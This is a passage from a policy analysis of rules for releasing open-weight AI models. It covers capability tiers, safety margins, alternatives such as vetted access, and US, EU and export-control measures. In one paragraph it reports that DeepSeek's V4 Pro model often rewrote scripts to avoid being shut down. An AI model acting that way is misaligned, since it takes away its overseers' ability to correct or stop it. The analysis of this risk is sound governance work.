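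A change of tier is harder to justify when the *restricted* frontier moves. Suppose the best restricted model improves from 80 to 90 on manipulation while the strongest open-weight model stays at 60. The candidate, which scores 81, now falls in L2 instead of L3. Nobody can download anything close to it, so publishing it would add just as much risk as before, yet DeepSeek no longer has to document a margin. The stronger restricted model might have helped defenders prepare, but the tier changes whether or not it did.

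### Classifying GLM-5.3

Applying the rule to a real model raises other problems. Suppose DeepSeek had made GLM-5.3 and had to classify it in August 2026. It was much better at hacking than earlier open-weight models, so it would have been at least L2. Whether it would have been L3 depends on the test. In Z.ai's results, it narrowly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which would put it in L3, but was far behind at turning flaws into attacks, which would put it in L2. The average of the two scores, 69.5% for GLM-5.3 and 80.9% for Mythos 5, would also put it in L2.

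The average treats the two skills as equally dangerous, although the ability to build attacks is probably the better guide to harm. For an open release, a cautious developer would use whichever test gives the highest tier. A developer who wanted to base the rule on likely harm would use the attack-building test, then examine closely how far the model is below the frontier. Either rule could be reasonable, but the developer has to choose one before seeing the scores.

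Staff would also have to decide whether Mythos 5 counts towards the frontier, since only vetted organisations can use it. ChinaTechNews describes the comparison group as leading closed models accessible through an API. If that leaves out models open only to selected customers, the frontier in the policy is lower than the real one and more candidates fall into L3, which makes the rule stricter, perhaps by accident. It also means a candidate's tier could change because an American company opened an existing model to more customers.

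Sorting models by ability can miss other dangers. Concordia AI judged DeepSeek's own V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so the model would probably be L1 in all of them. Yet V4 Pro often rewrote scripts to avoid being shut down. DeepSeek does assess a model's inclinations, and an L1 model still has to pass the standard assessment, but this result wouldn't move the model into a higher tier or bring it before the committee.

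### How wide the safety margin should be

The European code of practice is more specific about safety margins than DeepSeek is. It calls for a margin that covers improvements to a model after its assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around. All three matter more for an open release than for a hosted model, because the developer can't withdraw an open model if it proves more dangerous than expected.

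Suppose DeepSeek's red line for manipulation is at 95 on the invented scale, and the candidate scores 81. Staff add five points for test error and six for what later fine-tuning and better tools might add, for a total of 92, three points below the line. If they allow ten points for later improvement instead of six, the total is 96 and the model fails. The decision then depends on a guess about what strangers will do with the weights over several years. Staff cannot avoid guessing, but if they have to write the guess down, they can at least compare it with what happens to the model later.

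Biology has one real measurement to work from, Active Site's trial. Righetti's estimate of the risk changes when novices' success rises by a certain amount, and the top of the trial's rough interval was three percentage points below that amount. On that reading, the models of mid-2025 had a margin of about three points, before any allowance for better models or more practised users. A committee that saw only the trial's headline result, that the models made no significant difference, would probably think the margin was much wider.

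### Between a private model and a public one

A model that fails the test for open release can still be useful to people outside the company. *Beyond the Binary*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. DeepSeek's rule gives the easiest route to release to a model weaker than the strongest open-weight one, whereas the think tank's approach would still require the developer of such a model to provide evidence that it is safe. This requirement protects better against a series of releases that each look acceptable compared with the last, but small developers may struggle to pay for the evidence.

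The main alternatives to full release differ in what users get and in how much the developer can undo.

| Option | What outsiders gain | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access to a hosted model | Defenders and researchers can do work that ordinary filters block | Any user's future access |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers can adapt the model to their own data | Access to the model, including the modified version |
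| Weights for vetted laboratories | Researchers can study the model's internal workings and keep their data private | Very little once a copy has leaked |
| Delayed open release | Everyone gets everything, but later | The decision, until the day of release |

Vetted access works best when the weights stay with the developer. Suppose a company instead gives copies to 20 trusted laboratories, and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking its copy through theft or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak within a year is about 18%. With 200 laboratories, it is about 87%. Limited access can therefore become an open release without anyone choosing it, even if every laboratory is fairly careful.

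With hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples and the company does the training on its own computers. The company can inspect the examples, test the modified model and delete it if it proves dangerous. This is enough for a hospital that wants a model to learn its terminology, provided the hospital may send its data to another company. Researchers get less freedom than they would with the weights. Customers can also use the service to train away refusals, so the company has to test the modified models as well as the original.

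A developer can also publish a less dangerous version. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to lower the risk from open release. If this works, it could preserve most of the benefits of release. But hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so the companies may remove less of the ability than they intend or make the models worse for legitimate users. Testers would have to try to train the ability back in before anyone relied on it being gone.

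If the danger is hacking, the developer can delay the release until defences are ready, but it must define "ready". A fixed date is easy to announce but may have nothing to do with defenders' progress. A target, such as repairs on 90% of the affected systems, is tied more directly to that progress, but someone would have to measure it. The organisations best placed to do so are often the ones with unrepaired systems, and they may not want to disclose them.

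For biology, a target of this kind could delay a release almost indefinitely. That may be the right result, but a developer who expects it should call the decision a refusal to release the model. Otherwise customers will plan around a release that isn't coming, and defenders may believe they have a deadline when they don't. To address this, a rule can set a date on which the developer must review the evidence, without promising to release the model that day.

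### What governments can require

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the first full official US review of open weights. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government hold off on restrictions while it collected and evaluated evidence, and be ready to act.

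That position was sensible when a model like Mythos Preview was still almost two years away. Its weakness is that monitoring open models can reveal a danger only after people have downloaded them. Monitoring restricted models gives an earlier warning, but the warning is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it before an equivalent model is released openly.

The European Union imposes duties before release. Its AI Act exempts most developers of open models from some of the required paperwork, unless their model poses systemic risk. The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate other models as posing it. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

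None of this sets a fixed limit on capability. The number of training operations only determines which developers have to do the work, and it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. Withdrawal ends access to a hosted model, at least in Europe, but for an open-weight model it only stops official distribution, and existing copies remain usable. The assessment before release is therefore the part of the law that matters most.

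The American government currently relies on voluntary review. An executive order from June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Thirty days might just be enough, since CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights came out. But a Chinese developer has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the American government, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

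Three proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They would affect open-weight developers differently:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. This suits open weights, since a later decision can't recall them.
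- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers might not know in advance what would get a model blocked.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A terrorist's deliberate use of a downloaded model probably doesn't fit that description. Most of its measures would also take 18 months to start, and at a lag of four to seven months, open models would by then have long since passed today's restricted ones.

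### How far export controls reach

Export controls seem quicker to use because the government already has them. They work best on things a company still controls. The Commerce Department can require a licence before an American developer sends unpublished weights abroad. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so export rules can limit who uses or works on a model at home. An export control order led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models in June 2026.

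American export controls are much weaker once weights are public, because they generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can already obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted open-weight ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A future rule could try to stop American companies from publishing weights, but that might lead to a free speech dispute like the one over encryption software in the 1990s. In that dispute, a federal appeals court ruled against the government's limits on publishing source code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the limits. Model weights are less like human writing than source code is, so it's unclear how far that case would apply to them.

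American controls can't stop a Chinese company from uploading a model it trained itself. The US government could pressure American hosting sites, but people could still download the model elsewhere. Controls on advanced chips can slow the training of the next model, which lengthens the lag, but they may also make open release more attractive. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* attributes Beijing's support for open weights partly to its disadvantage in computing power. A company short of chips can't easily serve customers around the world from its own data centres, but it can let them run the model in theirs.

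The decisions that matter most for open weights may therefore be made in China. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force its developers to close their models, but *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed out in August that the open releases had continued. The Jamestown Foundation also quotes the Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. If Zhang is right, a release rule written by a company like DeepSeek could influence practice well outside China without any other government's approval.

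### A checklist for judging a release rule

These questions apply to a company's policy, a law or an industry standard. A rule can still work with a poor answer to one or two of them, but a poor answer to the second is serious because the rule then sets no limit on how dangerous open models can become.

1. Which models that are already public would the rule have stopped? If the answer is none, find out what a model would have to do to fail.
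2. Does a fixed limit apply to every candidate, or only to those that match or beat existing models?
3. Would two teams with the same test results put the model in the same tier? They need to know which tests count, which reference models to use, and what to do when a difference is within the margin of error.
4. What does the rule assume about the people who will modify the model? Look for a budget, a level of skill and an allowance for better methods after release.
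5. What happens in a domain where nobody has good evidence? For an irreversible release, an untested danger shouldn't count as a small one.
6. Who can refuse permission, and what would refusing cost them? An outside reviewer whom the developer can ignore has less influence than an employee with a veto, but the employee may need protection.
7. What do outsiders get to see before the weights are public? Afterwards they can still find mistakes, but they can't change the decision.
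8. If the developer delays a release, who is using the time, and what evidence would end the delay?
9. Does the developer count the effect on other releases? Publishing the strongest open-weight model makes it easier for every weaker one to pass a relative test, including the developer's own next model.
10. Who can change the rule, and would anyone notice? A promise to announce changes in advance is better than a policy page that the company can edit or remove overnight.
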